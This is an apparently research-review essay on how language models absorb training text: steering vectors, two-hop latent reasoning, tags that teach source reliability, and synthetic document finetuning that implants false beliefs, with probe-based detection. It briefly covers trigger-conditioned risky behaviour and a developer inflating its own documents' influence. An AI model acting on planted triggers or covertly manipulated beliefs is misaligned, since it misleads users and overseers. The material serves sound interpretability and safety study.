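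That doesn't mean the model deliberated. The coin task shows how an estimate can arise from updates alone. If the model gives heads a probability p and the document shows heads, the update raises the score of "heads" in proportion to 1 − p. If the document shows tails, it lowers that score in proportion to p. With a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, the average change is proportional to

0.7(1 − p) − 0.3p = 0.7 − p

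which is zero once p reaches 0.7. The model ends up predicting flips at the right rate, and no step in the process consisted of estimating the rate.

The arithmetic doesn't explain how the model can then state the bias in words. The model can do this only if the updates change something it uses both to predict flips and to answer questions. A similar account fits the cities. Many small changes to the weights would make "16,900" more likely after "Sydney", but most of them would help with only that document. A change that leads "City 50337" to activate what the model already knows about Paris would help with all 5,000 documents, so repeated updates would reinforce it.

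If this is right, training arrives at a conclusion because it helps to predict the training text. The conclusion that City 50337 is Paris does help, but the conclusion that ten commissioned articles deserve little weight does not, because the articles all assert the trait and doubting them makes none of their sentences easier to predict. Similarly, if whoever compiled the documents had left out half the tails of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, the share of heads in the data would be 0.7/0.85, and the model would settle on about 82%. Knowing that the articles share an origin might well help to predict their wording, so training could perhaps teach the model that fact, which is one of those needed to discount the articles, without teaching it to discount them.

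### One direction added to the activations

The change finetuning makes in such cases may be quite simple. According to *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, many of these results come from finetuning that adds roughly one constant vector, called a steering vector, to the model's activations, the internal states it computes at each layer. At the output layer, adding a vector v to the state h changes the score of a token with weights w from w·h to w·h + w·v, and w·v is the same for any text. If v points towards caution, words related to caution become more likely in any text.

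The evidence comes from Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. The researchers used LoRA, a common method that freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on, which in the main tests they attached to a single layer. They then recorded the add-on's contribution at 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from a passage about the battle of Trafalgar. Almost all of the contributions lay along the same line, whereas they should have pointed in different directions if the add-on had responded to the content.

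Next they extracted that direction and added it to the original model in place of the add-on. On a function task, this reproduced part of the effect, though less reliably. They also trained steering vectors from scratch. On three tasks (cities, functions, and learning to prefer risky or safe options), these vectors worked at least as well as the LoRA add-ons. For a model trained to choose safe options, the tokens closest to the learned direction included "lowering", "cautious", and Chinese and Russian words for reduction.

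The last result suggests that a model may seem to know itself without having examined its own choices. After such training, the vector that makes the model pick the safe option also makes it more likely to call itself "cautious" when asked for a description.

This account leaves several questions open, though. For the city and function tasks, the researchers added the directly trained vector only at the code name, so it was the same in every sentence about City 12345 but absent from other text. The vector that made the model treat City 12345 as London also had little in common with the difference between the model's activations on the two names, although one would expect them to be similar. Repeated training runs produced rather different vectors, and the researchers could not make sense of the tokens closest to the city and function vectors.

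The finetuning method also mattered. With add-ons on every layer, Gemma almost completely failed the city and function tests. GPT-3.5 had passed them after finetuning through OpenAI's service, but OpenAI does not disclose how the service changes the model, so it is unclear whether the same mechanism was at work in GPT-3.5.

In another task, Gemma learned to act riskily only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. Earlier work had found that models trained like this could report having such a trigger. Gemma couldn't, whether it was trained with LoRA or a steering vector, so there was no out-of-context reasoning to explain. Surprisingly, a vector added to every prompt still produced the conditional behaviour, apparently because it changed which earlier tokens the model attended to.

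None of these tasks trained the model on plain statements like the description of Pangolin. If a batch of commissioned articles acts through a single direction, it would push answers towards the trait regardless of who wrote them. The trigger result shows that a constant push can have conditional effects, so this mechanism doesn't rule out a discount that depends on the source, but nothing in the training would favour one.

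### Joining two facts without writing anything down

Discounting also requires a model to join facts that it learned separately. The standard test is a two-hop question, such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", which the model must answer without first writing out its reasoning. In *The Two-Hop Curse* (2024), Balesni, Korbak and Evans reported that models could not answer such questions at all when the facts were newly learned.

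The researchers invented 693 chains of facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They finetuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on 30 wordings of each fact. For 450 of the chains, the training data also included the two-hop question, such as where Russ's spouse was born, and its answer, both with and without written reasoning, so that the models could learn the skill. The test used the other 243 chains. The models did well when they wrote out their reasoning before answering, which is known as chain of thought, but scored at chance when they didn't. In the two models where the researchers could measure it, the correct city was then no more probable than a random city from the other answers.

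One suspected cause was the order in which the layers store the facts. A forward pass runs through the layers once, so a model that stores Hay's birthplace in an earlier layer than Russ's marriage will have passed the birthplace by the time it needs it. But if storage were random, the order would be right about half the time, and accuracy should be near 50% rather than zero. Training different layers on each fact to force the right order didn't help, nor did rewarding the model for representing "Hay" internally midway through the question. The models succeeded at least some of the time when both facts were in the same training document or in the prompt.

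The original paper concluded that language models lack a general ability to reason in several steps without writing the steps down. Its evidence was that nine leading models of the time failed completely on more than half the categories of two-hop questions about real facts. The revised version, *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, withdraws that conclusion and calls models "undeniably capable" of two-hop reasoning.

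A new experiment by Balesni, Korbak and Evans changed the conclusion. They finetuned Llama 3 8B on invented facts about made-up people, such as that Nadia's favourite programming language is Scala, and then asked who created her favourite language. The model already knew the second fact from pretraining. It answered about 20% of such questions correctly without writing out any reasoning, compared with about 65% when asked directly about the real language or other entity. This fits the results from Treutlein and colleagues' food questions, which also combined a new fact (which city it is) with an old one (what people eat there). In their revised paper, Balesni and colleagues warn that a model may seem to reason when it has only memorised an answer, or may seem incapable because the experiment is unlike its normal training.

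The original researchers suspected that an old second fact is easier to use than a new one because of a mismatch of roles. Training on "Russ is married to Hay" teaches the model to produce "Hay" as an output, whereas the two-hop question needs "Hay" as the starting point for another lookup. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in small models trained from scratch on artificial facts. The models could answer new two-hop questions only if the second fact was one of those that had already served as a second step in training. For the other facts, the upper layers had learned to turn a finished answer into a word but not to look up the fact from an internal representation. A model that ran the same layers twice did much better on these cases.

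Other work on artificial data also suggests that the form in which a model stores a fact matters. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* found signs that a model must learn each fact twice to answer two-hop questions without a chain of thought, but not with one. In *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025), a small addition to the training data taught the model to map each linking item to itself, which was enough to make such questions answerable.

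*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) is the most direct test on language models. After finetuning on a changed fact, such as a person's new citizenship, models of 7 to 8 billion parameters could state it at least 97% of the time. But they answered only about 30% of questions that used it as a first step, such as who leads the person's country. Shi found that the second step uses the middle layers' representation of the country, which was often still the old one after finetuning. Replacing that internal state with the model's usual state for the new country raised accuracy on one model from at most 28% to about 55%, so the model could take the second step if it had the right input. Shi then trained models to produce the right internal state themselves, which raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy on the revised test of Balesni and colleagues from 17% to 49%. That test did not require combining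 two newly learned facts.

Newer models are much better at combining facts learned in pretraining. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a test in 2026 with questions like "Which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death?"

| Model | Two-hop questions correct | Three-hop questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |

Both three-hop scores are close to what we'd expect if each join succeeded independently, which is about 36% (0.6 × 0.6) for Gemini and 10% for Opus. Informal testing suggests that GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, can manage four or five hops. However, these are all old facts, which may have appeared thousands of times in a model's training data in different settings. The models that failed to combine two newly finetuned facts were released in 2024, and it's unclear whether a model like Astra would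 also fail.

### The steps of a discount

Suppose a model has trained on the ten articles that say it always tells users when it is unsure. To discount them, it needs three facts: that its claim to have this trait rests on these articles, that a developer commissioned them, and that commissioned articles are weak evidence. The third is general knowledge from pretraining. The other two are new, and the table shows how easily the model could combine them.

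| Step | What the model must join | Closest evidence | Can it do this silently? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer commissioned the articles, so they are weak evidence | A new fact and an old one | About 20% in the test of Balesni and colleagues | Sometimes, and probably more often in recent models |
| The claim rests on the articles, and the developer commissioned them | Two new facts from separate documents | Chance level in the test of Balesni and colleagues | No clear evidence that it can |
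| The same step, with both facts in one document | Two new facts learned together | Above chance in the same work | Sometimes |
| The evidence is weak, so the claim is less likely | A judgement of the evidence and an answer that training has already strengthened | None of these experiments | Untested |

The difference between the second and third rows matters in practice. If a document reads "the developer commissioned a series of articles in March", the model has to connect the series with the trait itself. A document that reads "the developer commissioned the articles claiming that this model tells users when it is unsure" already makes that connection. The model then only has to add what it has learned about commissioned writing, which models can sometimes do.

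Without some such document, the model may be unable to identify the evidence behind its claim. Training changes a layer by the sum of contributions from every document, but the trained model has only the total, with no record of which articles strengthened which answer.

In principle, a model could use a source's track record to judge how far to trust it, without knowing that commissioned writing is weak evidence. Imran and colleagues interpret the 2023 TechNews result as abduction, in which a model infers that a source is reliable because this would explain why other text agrees with it. But this inference requires other text that could have disagreed with the source, and for an obscure trait, ten articles may be all the text there is.

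Even a model that can make every join might not do so if the question doesn't prompt it to. A two-hop question includes its intermediate step, so the phrase "Russ's spouse" prompts the model to look up the spouse first. But a user who asks "Do you tell people when you're unsure?" doesn't mention any articles or developer. The model can recall the direct answer in one step, and models recall finetuned facts of that kind almost perfectly. To take the source into account without writing out its reasoning, the model would have to make at least two joins, and the result would have to outweigh the direct answer.

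These experiments also don't test the kind of inference in the last row of the table. The answer to every two-hop test is a name or a number that the model can look up. To discount evidence, a model has to change its confidence, and working out by how much requires estimating the likelihood ratio. A model might correctly retrieve that the evidence is weak and still give the same answer about the trait.

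A chain of thought removes several of these obstacles. Once the model has written "I know this from a series of articles", those words are in context, and it can treat who commissioned the articles as a separate one-hop question. The models that scored at chance on the question about Russ's spouse did well when they could write "Hay" first. However, they had been trained on worked examples and prompted to answer step by step. A model answering an ordinary user would have to bring up sources on its own, and it can write down where a claim came from only if its training included that information.

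## Random tags that teach a model which sources to learn from

If earlier training had already changed how much a model learns from each source, the model would not need to trace its beliefs back to their sources. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) looked for this effect, implicit meta-learning, in *Meta- (out-of-context) learning in neural networks*. In their example, a Wikipedia article probably helps more than a post on the message board 4chan in predicting other text, so a model might come to internalise text more strongly when it resembles Wikipedia. They used random strings in place of real sources so that the model's existing knowledge of a source could not affect the result.

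### Training in two stages

The researchers took 4,000 famous people from a public database and wrote six questions about each, on gender, birth, death, region, occupation and nationality. They then replaced every name with an alias, a random string of characters, so a training document might contain a question about when xyz was born and the answer "1st century BC". Other documents, called definitions, linked an alias to a name and included a tag, which was also a random string. For example, "qwerty xyz Cleopatra" means that xyz is Cleopatra, and qwerty is the tag.

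The first stage of training used two tags. Definitions with the reliable tag always named the person described in the questions about that alias, while definitions with the unreliable tag always named someone else. Each definition was in a separate document from the questions about its alias, so the model never had both in context. The training data included five of the six questions about each alias, and the researchers kept the sixth for testing.

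In the second stage, the researchers trained the model on definitions of new aliases, some with each tag, and gave it no questions about them, so the tag was the only clue to whether a definition was true. They then asked all six questions about each new alias and marked an answer correct if it fitted the person named in the definition, whichever tag the definition had.

The table shows how the 2023 version divided up the 4,000 people.

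| People | Definition in the training data | Questions in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Reliable tag, right person | Yes, in stage one |
| 1,000 | Unreliable tag, wrong person | Yes, in stage one |
| 400 | None | Yes, in stage one |
| 400 | None | Yes, in stage one, with real names |
| 400 | Reliable tag | No (definitions in stage two) |
| 400 | Unreliable tag | No (definitions in stage two) |
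| 400 | None | No |

The main experiment used Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters. The researchers ran the experiment 20 times, with new aliases, new tags and a new division of the people each time.

### What the model internalised

After stage one, the model answered held-out questions about an alias better if it had trained on a reliable definition than if it had trained on none. This is expected, because connecting xyz with Cleopatra makes all five training answers easier to predict. But unreliable definitions made the held-out answers slightly worse than no definition did. The model had internalised these definitions to some extent, although this could only make its training answers harder to predict. Krasheninnikov and colleagues concluded that usefulness for prediction can't be the only reason a model internalises a statement.

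They also asked for the name behind each alias, a kind of question that the training data did not contain. Where the definition was false, the model never gave the name of the person whom its five training answers described. It had learned the answers without working out whom they were about, unlike the GPT-3.5 models that identified Paris from scattered distances. (Five facts such as "actor" and "19th century" may not single out one person, though.)

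The main result came from stage two, where the model answered questions about the new aliases more accurately when their definitions had the reliable tag, although nothing in that stage rewarded it for treating the tags differently. Its training losses on the two kinds of definition were essentially identical, so it had learned to predict both equally well but used the reliably tagged ones more when it answered questions. Krasheninnikov and colleagues show the size of the accuracy gap only in graphs and describe it as small but significant. The gap was substantially larger when they asked for names.

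The researchers used the same step size for both tags, and the near-identical losses suggest that the model found the two kinds of definition about equally unexpected. By the formula for a single update, the difference then likely came from the overlap between the model's states on the definition and on the question, along with the corresponding effects in earlier layers. So stage one had apparently changed how much an update on a definition affected the model's answers to questions about the same alias, and the change depended on the tag.

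The effect was about as strong when the researchers mixed the two stages, and it also appeared with questions about books and films. It did not depend on pretraining. The researchers trained a small model from scratch on 8,000 aliases for numbers from 0 to 99, with questions about whether an alias's number was in a list of eight. The effect there was weak but highly significant over 50 runs. With more than the usual 12 training questions per alias, the model could reach 99% accuracy, but the definitions no longer made a difference, presumably because it could work out the numbers from the questions alone.

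The effect also occurred in an image classifier. Each alias was a grid of handwritten digits, and each tag was a strip of black and white squares along the top of the image. The effect appeared once there were at least 50 aliases and became stronger with more.

### When the effect grows or disappears

In a further experiment, each tag was right only some of the time in stage one. When both tags were right half the time, they had no effect, and the model internalised definitions based on whether they agreed with the questions. As the tags became more reliable, they had more effect on which definitions the model internalised. At 95% reliability, it internalised false definitions with the reliable tag more than true definitions with the unreliable one.

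A rational reader would not have gone that far. With no other evidence, a tag that is right 95% of the time gives odds of 19:1 in favour of a new definition. But the training data also contained five answers about each alias. If those answers describe xyz as a man born in the 19th century, xyz isn't Cleopatra, however reliable the tag has been.

The order of the tag, alias and name also mattered. The standard order was tag, alias, name. When the name came before the alias, the effect disappeared on questions about names. This fits the "reversal curse", which other researchers discovered at about the same time: a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn "B is A". When the order was alias, name, tag, the effect also disappeared on questions about names, but a weaker version remained on the ordinary questions. The way updates are computed partly explains this, because a tag that comes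 after the name can't affect the model's state when it predicts the name.

The results for other models are mixed. Llama 2 7B and the larger models in the GPT-Neo family showed the effect, but on the harder questions about creative works only the largest GPT-Neo model did. A smaller model may know too little about a person for a definition to help it. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2024), the revised version of the paper, also counts T5-3B, a model with a different architecture, as a successful replication, but the results in its appendix are weaker. In two-stage training, the difference in stage one was barely visible on the questions about people, and neither effect seemed to be present on the questions about creative works.

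Larger training batches, in which more documents contribute to each update, weakened the effect. It practically vanished with nearly the whole dataset in one batch, but the model also did worse on every group of questions.

On one test, the model internalised definitions with a new tag, which it had not seen in stage one, more strongly than definitions with the reliable tag. The model may therefore mostly have learned to discount definitions with the unreliable tag, and the gap between the two original tags doesn't show that it had come to favour the reliable one. If so, the model would not discount a source with no record, and ten commissioned articles in an unfamiliar style would have their full effect.

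### Do the tags come to mean "true" and "false"?

The simplest explanation would be that the model learns in stage one that one tag means something like "is" and the other something like "is not". The stage two data would then mean that one new alias is Darwin and another is not Curie, so it would be unsurprising if the model connected only the first alias with the person named.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested part of this idea by skipping stage one and using the words "is" and "is not" as tags. The model internalised the "is" statements better than the "is not" statements when asked for names, but not when asked about attributes such as the country where the person lived. The random tags had produced a gap on both kinds of question. Since the ordinary words didn't reproduce the whole effect, it seems unlikely that random tags produce it just by acquiring the same meanings.

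The explanation also leaves unclear why knowing what the tags mean should change how the model updates. Krasheninnikov, in a post also titled *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, points out that a model could use this knowledge only when a tag is in context. Neither stage of training contained questions about the new aliases that could have encouraged the model to update differently depending on the tag.

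### Does the model check the tag when it answers?

Another explanation, which the researchers call selective retrieval, is that the difference arises at inference. In stage one, the model might store definitions with the two tags in slightly different ways and learn to retrieve mainly the reliable ones when it answers questions. It would then store new definitions in much the same way as old ones with the same tag, so it would retrieve the new reliable ones more often too.

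This comes closest to the everyday idea of discounting, in which a model recalls that it learned about xyz from a poor source and disregards the claim. To test for this, Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the model's internal states as it processed a question about an alias. The probe had to predict which tag the alias's definition had carried.

In the standard word order, the probe did no better than chance and couldn't detect whether the alias had had a definition. With the alias first and the tag second, the probe succeeded, perhaps because the model then learned to predict the tag from the alias. But the effect appears in both orders, so it doesn't seem to depend on the model having information about the tag when it answers.

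A failed linear probe doesn't prove the information is absent, since the model might represent it in a form the probe can't detect. The researchers also ran this test on aliases from stage one, before the model had trained on the new definitions. Still, similar probes can recover some facts about a model's training. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) used them to distinguish aliases learned early from those learned late, with about 90% accuracy.

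Krasheninnikov describes the original selective retrieval hypothesis as wrong or at least incomplete, but the researchers consider a modified version plausible. The model might always retrieve from where it stores reliable definitions, and get only noise for an alias that never had one. It then wouldn't need to check the tag, but it's unclear why the probe couldn't distinguish noise from a stored name.

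The result was different when the researchers put each definition in the prompt, directly before the question. The model then learned to rely on definitions with the reliable tag and ignore those with the unreliable one, including for new aliases. It could do this at inference because the tag was in the prompt. In more recent work on reliability, the source or cue is often also visible to the model when it answers. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), models followed a source's false claims more often when the prompt said the source was more accurate. *Correct Labels Are Not Enough* (2026) trained models on multiple-choice questions with an annotation that marked the correct option some of the time, and the models followed the annotation more if it had been more reliable in training. Neither result shows that a model internalises less from a poor source that is no longer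 in the prompt.

### Do the gradients line up?

The remaining explanation concerns the updates themselves. Let L_D be the loss on a definition and L_Q the loss on a question about the same alias. An update on the definition changes the weights by −η∇L_D, where η is the step size and ∇ stands for the gradient. If the step is small, the loss on the question changes by approximately

−η(∇L_Q·∇L_D)

When the two gradients point in similar directions, their dot product is positive, and training on the definition also makes the right answer to the question more probable. There is no such effect when the gradients are at right angles.

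Krasheninnikov and colleagues cite an earlier theory that training in small random batches favours weights at which the gradients from different batches are similar. They suggest that stage one moves the model to weights where the gradient of a definition with the reliable tag lines up with the gradients of questions about its alias. If the gradients for false definitions lined up in the same way, training on a false definition would push the answers towards the wrong person.

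To test this, they took a model that had completed only stage one and calculated the gradients that the new definitions and the matching questions would produce. Definitions with the reliable tag had gradients that aligned better with those of their questions, measured by both the dot product and cosine similarity, which is the dot product divided by the lengths of the two gradients. The model had not yet trained on any of the new definitions, so its weights already favoured the reliable tag.

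This is good evidence that at least part of the effect arises in the updates, but it does less to explain why. To a first approximation, the gradients lining up means that an update on the definition helps with the question, which is the effect to be explained.

The evidence that small batches cause the alignment is weaker. The theory is about the variance of the gradients, and the measure closest to variance is the squared distance between them. For the new definitions, this showed no difference between the tags, or possibly the opposite of the one expected. The results don't contradict each other, because the squared distance between gradients a and b is

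|a|² + |b|² − 2a·b

and the gradients for the reliable tag were also longer. Two gradients of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.1 have a squared distance of 1.8, whereas two of length 1.2 with a similarity of 0.2 have a squared distance of about 2.3. The second pair is better aligned but further apart. On the definitions from stage one, all three measures favoured the reliable tag.

The tags mattered less with larger batches, which also fits the theory, since the preference for similar gradients should weaken as batches grow. But large batches made the models worse in general, which could by itself explain this. Krasheninnikov and colleagues think that gradient alignment is part of the mechanism but leave open what produces it.

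Imran and colleagues classify this result, like the TechNews one, as abduction about a source's reliability. That may describe the overall pattern well, but if the gradient measurements are a guide, the supposed inference is already part of how the weights respond to new text, and no later reasoning step has to apply it to each definition.

### Usefulness for prediction and the author's motive

In these experiments, past training makes later updates behave as if the model discounted a source, although the process includes no step for judging whether to believe it. *Implicit capabilities of language models* (2025), the doctoral thesis of the paper's lead author, stresses that this happens even though the loss treats all the statements identically. The update rule stays the same, but past training has changed the weights it acts on, so a given piece of text has a different effect.

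As with TechNews, a tag had its effect because the text it marked agreed with other training text, which didn't have to be true. The data contained nothing about anyone's motives. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings could make a source seem reliable if they appear often enough in the training data.

Suppose the developer who commissioned the ten articles also publishes technical notes about its model's size and release date, and news reports in the training data confirm these details. The developer's usual style could then work like the reliable tag, and the model might internalise the commissioned articles more strongly because of the notes. A reader who knew about the commission would trust the developer on the release date but give its articles about the trait little weight. Implicit meta-learning could produce the same distinction only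 if the training data included examples in which the developer's descriptions of traits conflicted with other text, and if the wording distinguished those descriptions from the notes.

Even then, the result would differ from the reader's discount, because she counts the whole commission once, however many articles it produces. A learned tag can weaken the effect of each article, but the effects still add up, so a developer might overcome the discount by commissioning more articles and varying their wording.

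It's also uncertain how much of this happens in ordinary training. Krasheninnikov and colleagues used only toy datasets, which they name as a limitation. In later work with more realistic documents, apparent credibility had only a weak effect. Real documents rarely carry a mark as consistent as a fixed random string. Their style and origin are correlated with their subject, which also affects how an update carries over to later questions.

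But developers could create such a mark on purpose. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that teaching models which sources are reliable could help against misinformation. A developer could finetune a model on labelled promotional descriptions of AI systems together with test results that contradict them, so that the model learns less from later descriptions with the same label. A developer could also use this method to give its own documents more influence, by putting its label first on statements that other documents confirm, and then on the descriptions it wants the model to adopt.

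## False claims placed in the weights and in the prompt

Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) is the closest experimental match for the ten commissioned articles. Researchers order thousands of documents that presuppose a chosen claim, and would do so whether or not the claim were true. A rational reader who knew this would learn almost nothing about the claim from the documents. Unlike the random tags, the documents also have no track record that the model could have learned to use in earlier training.

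### Forty thousand documents for one claim

In the procedure described in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, 2025), researchers start with a detailed description of a world in which the claim is true, called a "universe context", and a list of key facts drawn from it. For each key fact, a language model lists types of document that might mention it, such as news articles or textbooks, and comes up with specific document ideas for each type. It then writes several documents for each idea and revises them to make them more realistic and consistent. The researchers finetune a second model on these documents as if they were ordinary pretraining text. They mostly finetuned Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, on 40,000 documents per claim. Researchers were still using much the same procedure in 2026, according to *Practical Learnings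 from Synthetic Document Finetuning*.

The method is meant for uses such as giving a model a false belief about its situation to see how it would behave if the belief were true, or overwriting dangerous knowledge with plausible errors. Most of these uses require the model to rely on the false claim, not just repeat it.

Wang and colleagues tested this with multiple-choice and open questions. In their hardest test, the model read descriptions of the true and false versions and reasoned about which was more likely. The finetuned models came to believe a wide range of false claims, but not the most implausible ones. On the hardest test, belief fell steadily as the claims became less plausible.

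The researchers also reported telling a model about the technique and asking it to answer with what is true rather than what it had been trained to believe. The model couldn't identify which of its beliefs were implanted, and it kept giving the implanted answers. A critic of the method doubted that such beliefs go very deep, comparing the models to Soviet party members who could recite *Pravda*'s propaganda on the right occasions without necessarily believing it. The researchers replied that the assistant had adopted the claim even though they had trained on text resembling web pages, not on chats in which the assistant recites it.

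### How deep an implanted belief goes

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this. They define a deep belief as one that affects the model's answers on related subjects, survives scrutiny and challenge, and has an internal representation like that of genuine knowledge. They implanted 24 false facts of four classes, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open model from Meta.

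| Class | Example of an implanted claim | What the model knew before |
|---|---|---|
| After the knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing that contradicts it |
| Before the knowledge cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | News reports that contradict it |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge that contradicts it on inspection |
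| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law | Basic science that contradicts it |

The training data for each fact consisted of 40,000 synthetic documents of about 500 tokens each, or 20 million tokens in total, and 40,000 ordinary web documents. Each synthetic document began with a fixed tag, but the researchers did not train the model to predict it. Models trained without the web documents and the tag tended to bring up the implanted fact when answering unrelated questions.

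The researchers compared SDF with prompting and direct weight editing. For prompting, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 20 system prompts (instructions placed before the conversation) meant to be as convincing as possible, and the researchers used the best one for each fact. For weight editing, they used AlphaEdit, which overwrites the stored association between a subject and an object. AlphaEdit handles single sentences, so they split each universe context into many small claims.

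Direct editing performed poorly throughout, often implanting one aspect of a claim without the rest. Prompting and SDF both affected how models handled related tasks. A model that believed cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F would use 450°F in code for a smart oven, and the belief could also affect its estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. SDF had these effects even though the training documents looked nothing like the tasks. Its results for events after the cutoff are less impressive than they look. The researchers had chosen surprising real events, so the false versions seemed likely to the model even before training.

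Varied documents mattered most for these wider effects. With the total fixed at 40,000 documents, generating them from more distinct prompts hardly changed the model's answers to direct questions but greatly improved its performance on related tasks. This variety helped the model use the claim, as the 300 rewordings of each chatbot description did, although it would give a rational reader no further evidence.

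### Asking the model to doubt itself

Slocum and colleagues then tried to make the models discount the claims at inference. In one test, they used the system prompt to tell the model that it had just been finetuned on something false and that it should "answer according to what you actually believe, not what you were taught". This lowered belief only slightly in the SDF models but substantially in the prompted ones. In another test, models had to find what was false in a text that agreed with the implanted claim. The SDF models usually failed, except with the least plausible claims. In a third, Claude Sonnet 4 argued against the claim over four turns. Prompted models often gave up the claim, while SDF models mostly kept defending it and sometimes tried to persuade Sonnet with details from the training documents.

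The first result isn't obviously irrational. Someone who learns that one of a thousand things they were taught at school was a deliberate lie has little reason to doubt any particular one. But the prompt also included an instruction to apply the warning to the question that followed, which suggests that the lie concerned that question. A reader who drew that conclusion would rely on whatever else she knew. The model had plenty of other information about baking temperatures but none about events after its cutoff, so for those events the sensible response would have been "I don't know."

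To test whether more reasoning would reduce belief, the researchers implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They asked for up to 30 steps of thought, requested increasingly rigorous analysis, told the model to think for periods of up to a working day, or forced it to use a set number of tokens. With all four methods, they also told the model to consider whether its knowledge was reliable. None of the methods consistently reduced belief, although the researchers stopped at 1,200 tokens because the model then started repeating itself. The model switched between accepting and rejecting a claim during its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. On the cake claim, it noted that 350°F is common advice and still chose 450°F.

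Slocum and colleagues suspect that current reasoning training does not reward models for questioning their firm beliefs. If so, a model trained to question them might behave differently. Within several model families, though, larger models by default believed the claims at least as strongly as smaller ones did, and the method worked especially well on GPT-4.1.

Another experiment tested whether knowing about SDF would help a model discount what it had learned. The researchers trained some models on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post about the technique before training them on the false documents. For other models, they placed the post in the system prompt after SDF. Neither group believed the false claims any less. The researchers had removed the claims under test from the post, so the models could learn from it that developers implant beliefs, but not which of their own beliefs had been implanted.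 To discount a claim, a model would have had to make that connection itself.

Models retain some trace of what they trained on. After training on the synthetic documents without web text or the tag, a model could sometimes name their subject when told that it had recently been finetuned on false information. But it was about as likely to do so when told that the information was true. Slocum and colleagues conclude that the subject was prominent in the model's processing, not that the model had identified the information as false. Adding the web text and the tag removed most of this ability. Asking about "surprising beliefs" still often revealed the implanted claim, because the documents had described it as surprising.

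Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that finetuning on a narrow subject strongly biases a model's activations, and that researchers can work out the subject from the bias. A model that could use this information might recognise, for example, that it had trained heavily on cakes. That would be a reason to check its beliefs about cakes, although it would not show that they were false.

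### The model with the wrong law of gravity

Wang and colleagues trained Haiku on documents claiming that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, when it actually weakens with the square. The trained model used the false law to solve a physics problem, but when it was shown descriptions of both laws and asked which was real, it chose the inverse-square law. Slocum and colleagues' model also used the cubic law in physics problems but flagged it as false when asked to critique a text that asserted it.

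By the behavioural definition of belief, the model believes the cubic law in one setting and not in the other. This is probably because training did not erase the correct law, which the model had seen very often in pretraining. A physics problem puts the model in a state like those in which it learned to apply the cubic law, while a request to find errors draws on what it knows about mistakes in physics, which favours the square law. Consistent with this, adding the false claim to an SDF model's system prompt significantly reduced belief in the egregious claims, perhaps because seeing them spelled out made the conflict with what the model already knew more obvious.

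Such splits make it hard to tell whether implantation has succeeded. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, which replicated some of Wang and colleagues' results, treats measurement as the central problem for this reason. It argues that language models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs that researchers can easily check.

When the model rejects the cubic law, it does so because the law conflicts with what it has learned about gravity, not because of why the documents were written. The conflict would be the same if an honest but mistaken physicist had written them. In the reader's rule, background knowledge like this affects the prior odds, while the fact that the documents were commissioned affects the likelihood ratio.

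Prior plausibility predicts how well SDF works. Before training, the researchers measured how much probability the model gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions on each fact. That probability accounted for about 60% of the variation in success between the 24 facts on most tests (an r² near 0.6). The model's own ratings of each claim's plausibility, on a scale from 1 to 10, predicted success only weakly.

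This is compatible with unexpected text producing a larger push than expected text, because an implausible claim also starts at a lower probability. The rise in score that took a token from 2% to 44% in the earlier example would take one from 0.01% to only about 0.4%. An implausible claim can thus take many more documents to implant even if the model updates normally on each one. In the experiments, belief in most claims emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and adding documents increased belief most for the egregious claims.

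### What probes detect

If the models were only acting as though the claims were true, their internal states might show it. To check, Slocum and colleagues trained a truth probe, which uses a model's activations to separate true statements from false ones. They trained it on 200 true and false answers to general-knowledge questions, then applied it to the implanted claims. Except for the most egregious claims, the probe mostly classified the implanted version as true and the real one as false. It did the same for the prompted models, even though they soon abandoned their claims when challenged. A positive result is therefore weak evidence of a firm belief.

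A stricter test used the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in one model and included 20 more facts without training the model on them. They then trained probes to separate true from false on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested them on the one left out. The probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the knowledge cutoff and three of the five about events before it.

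So for most claims, probes can use the model's activations to distinguish an implanted falsehood from genuine knowledge, but they may not be detecting disbelief. The researchers found that one probe relied partly on features for hypothetical scenarios and for how normal a text seems. It may have been detecting the synthetic documents' style, since they contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does. The researchers also implanted true facts, which ruled out the simplest alternative explanation, that a probe detects only that the training text was synthetic.

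A probe can also find a difference that the model never uses. Researchers have proposed a more demanding test that would train the model to tell implanted facts from true ones using half of the facts, then test it on the rest.

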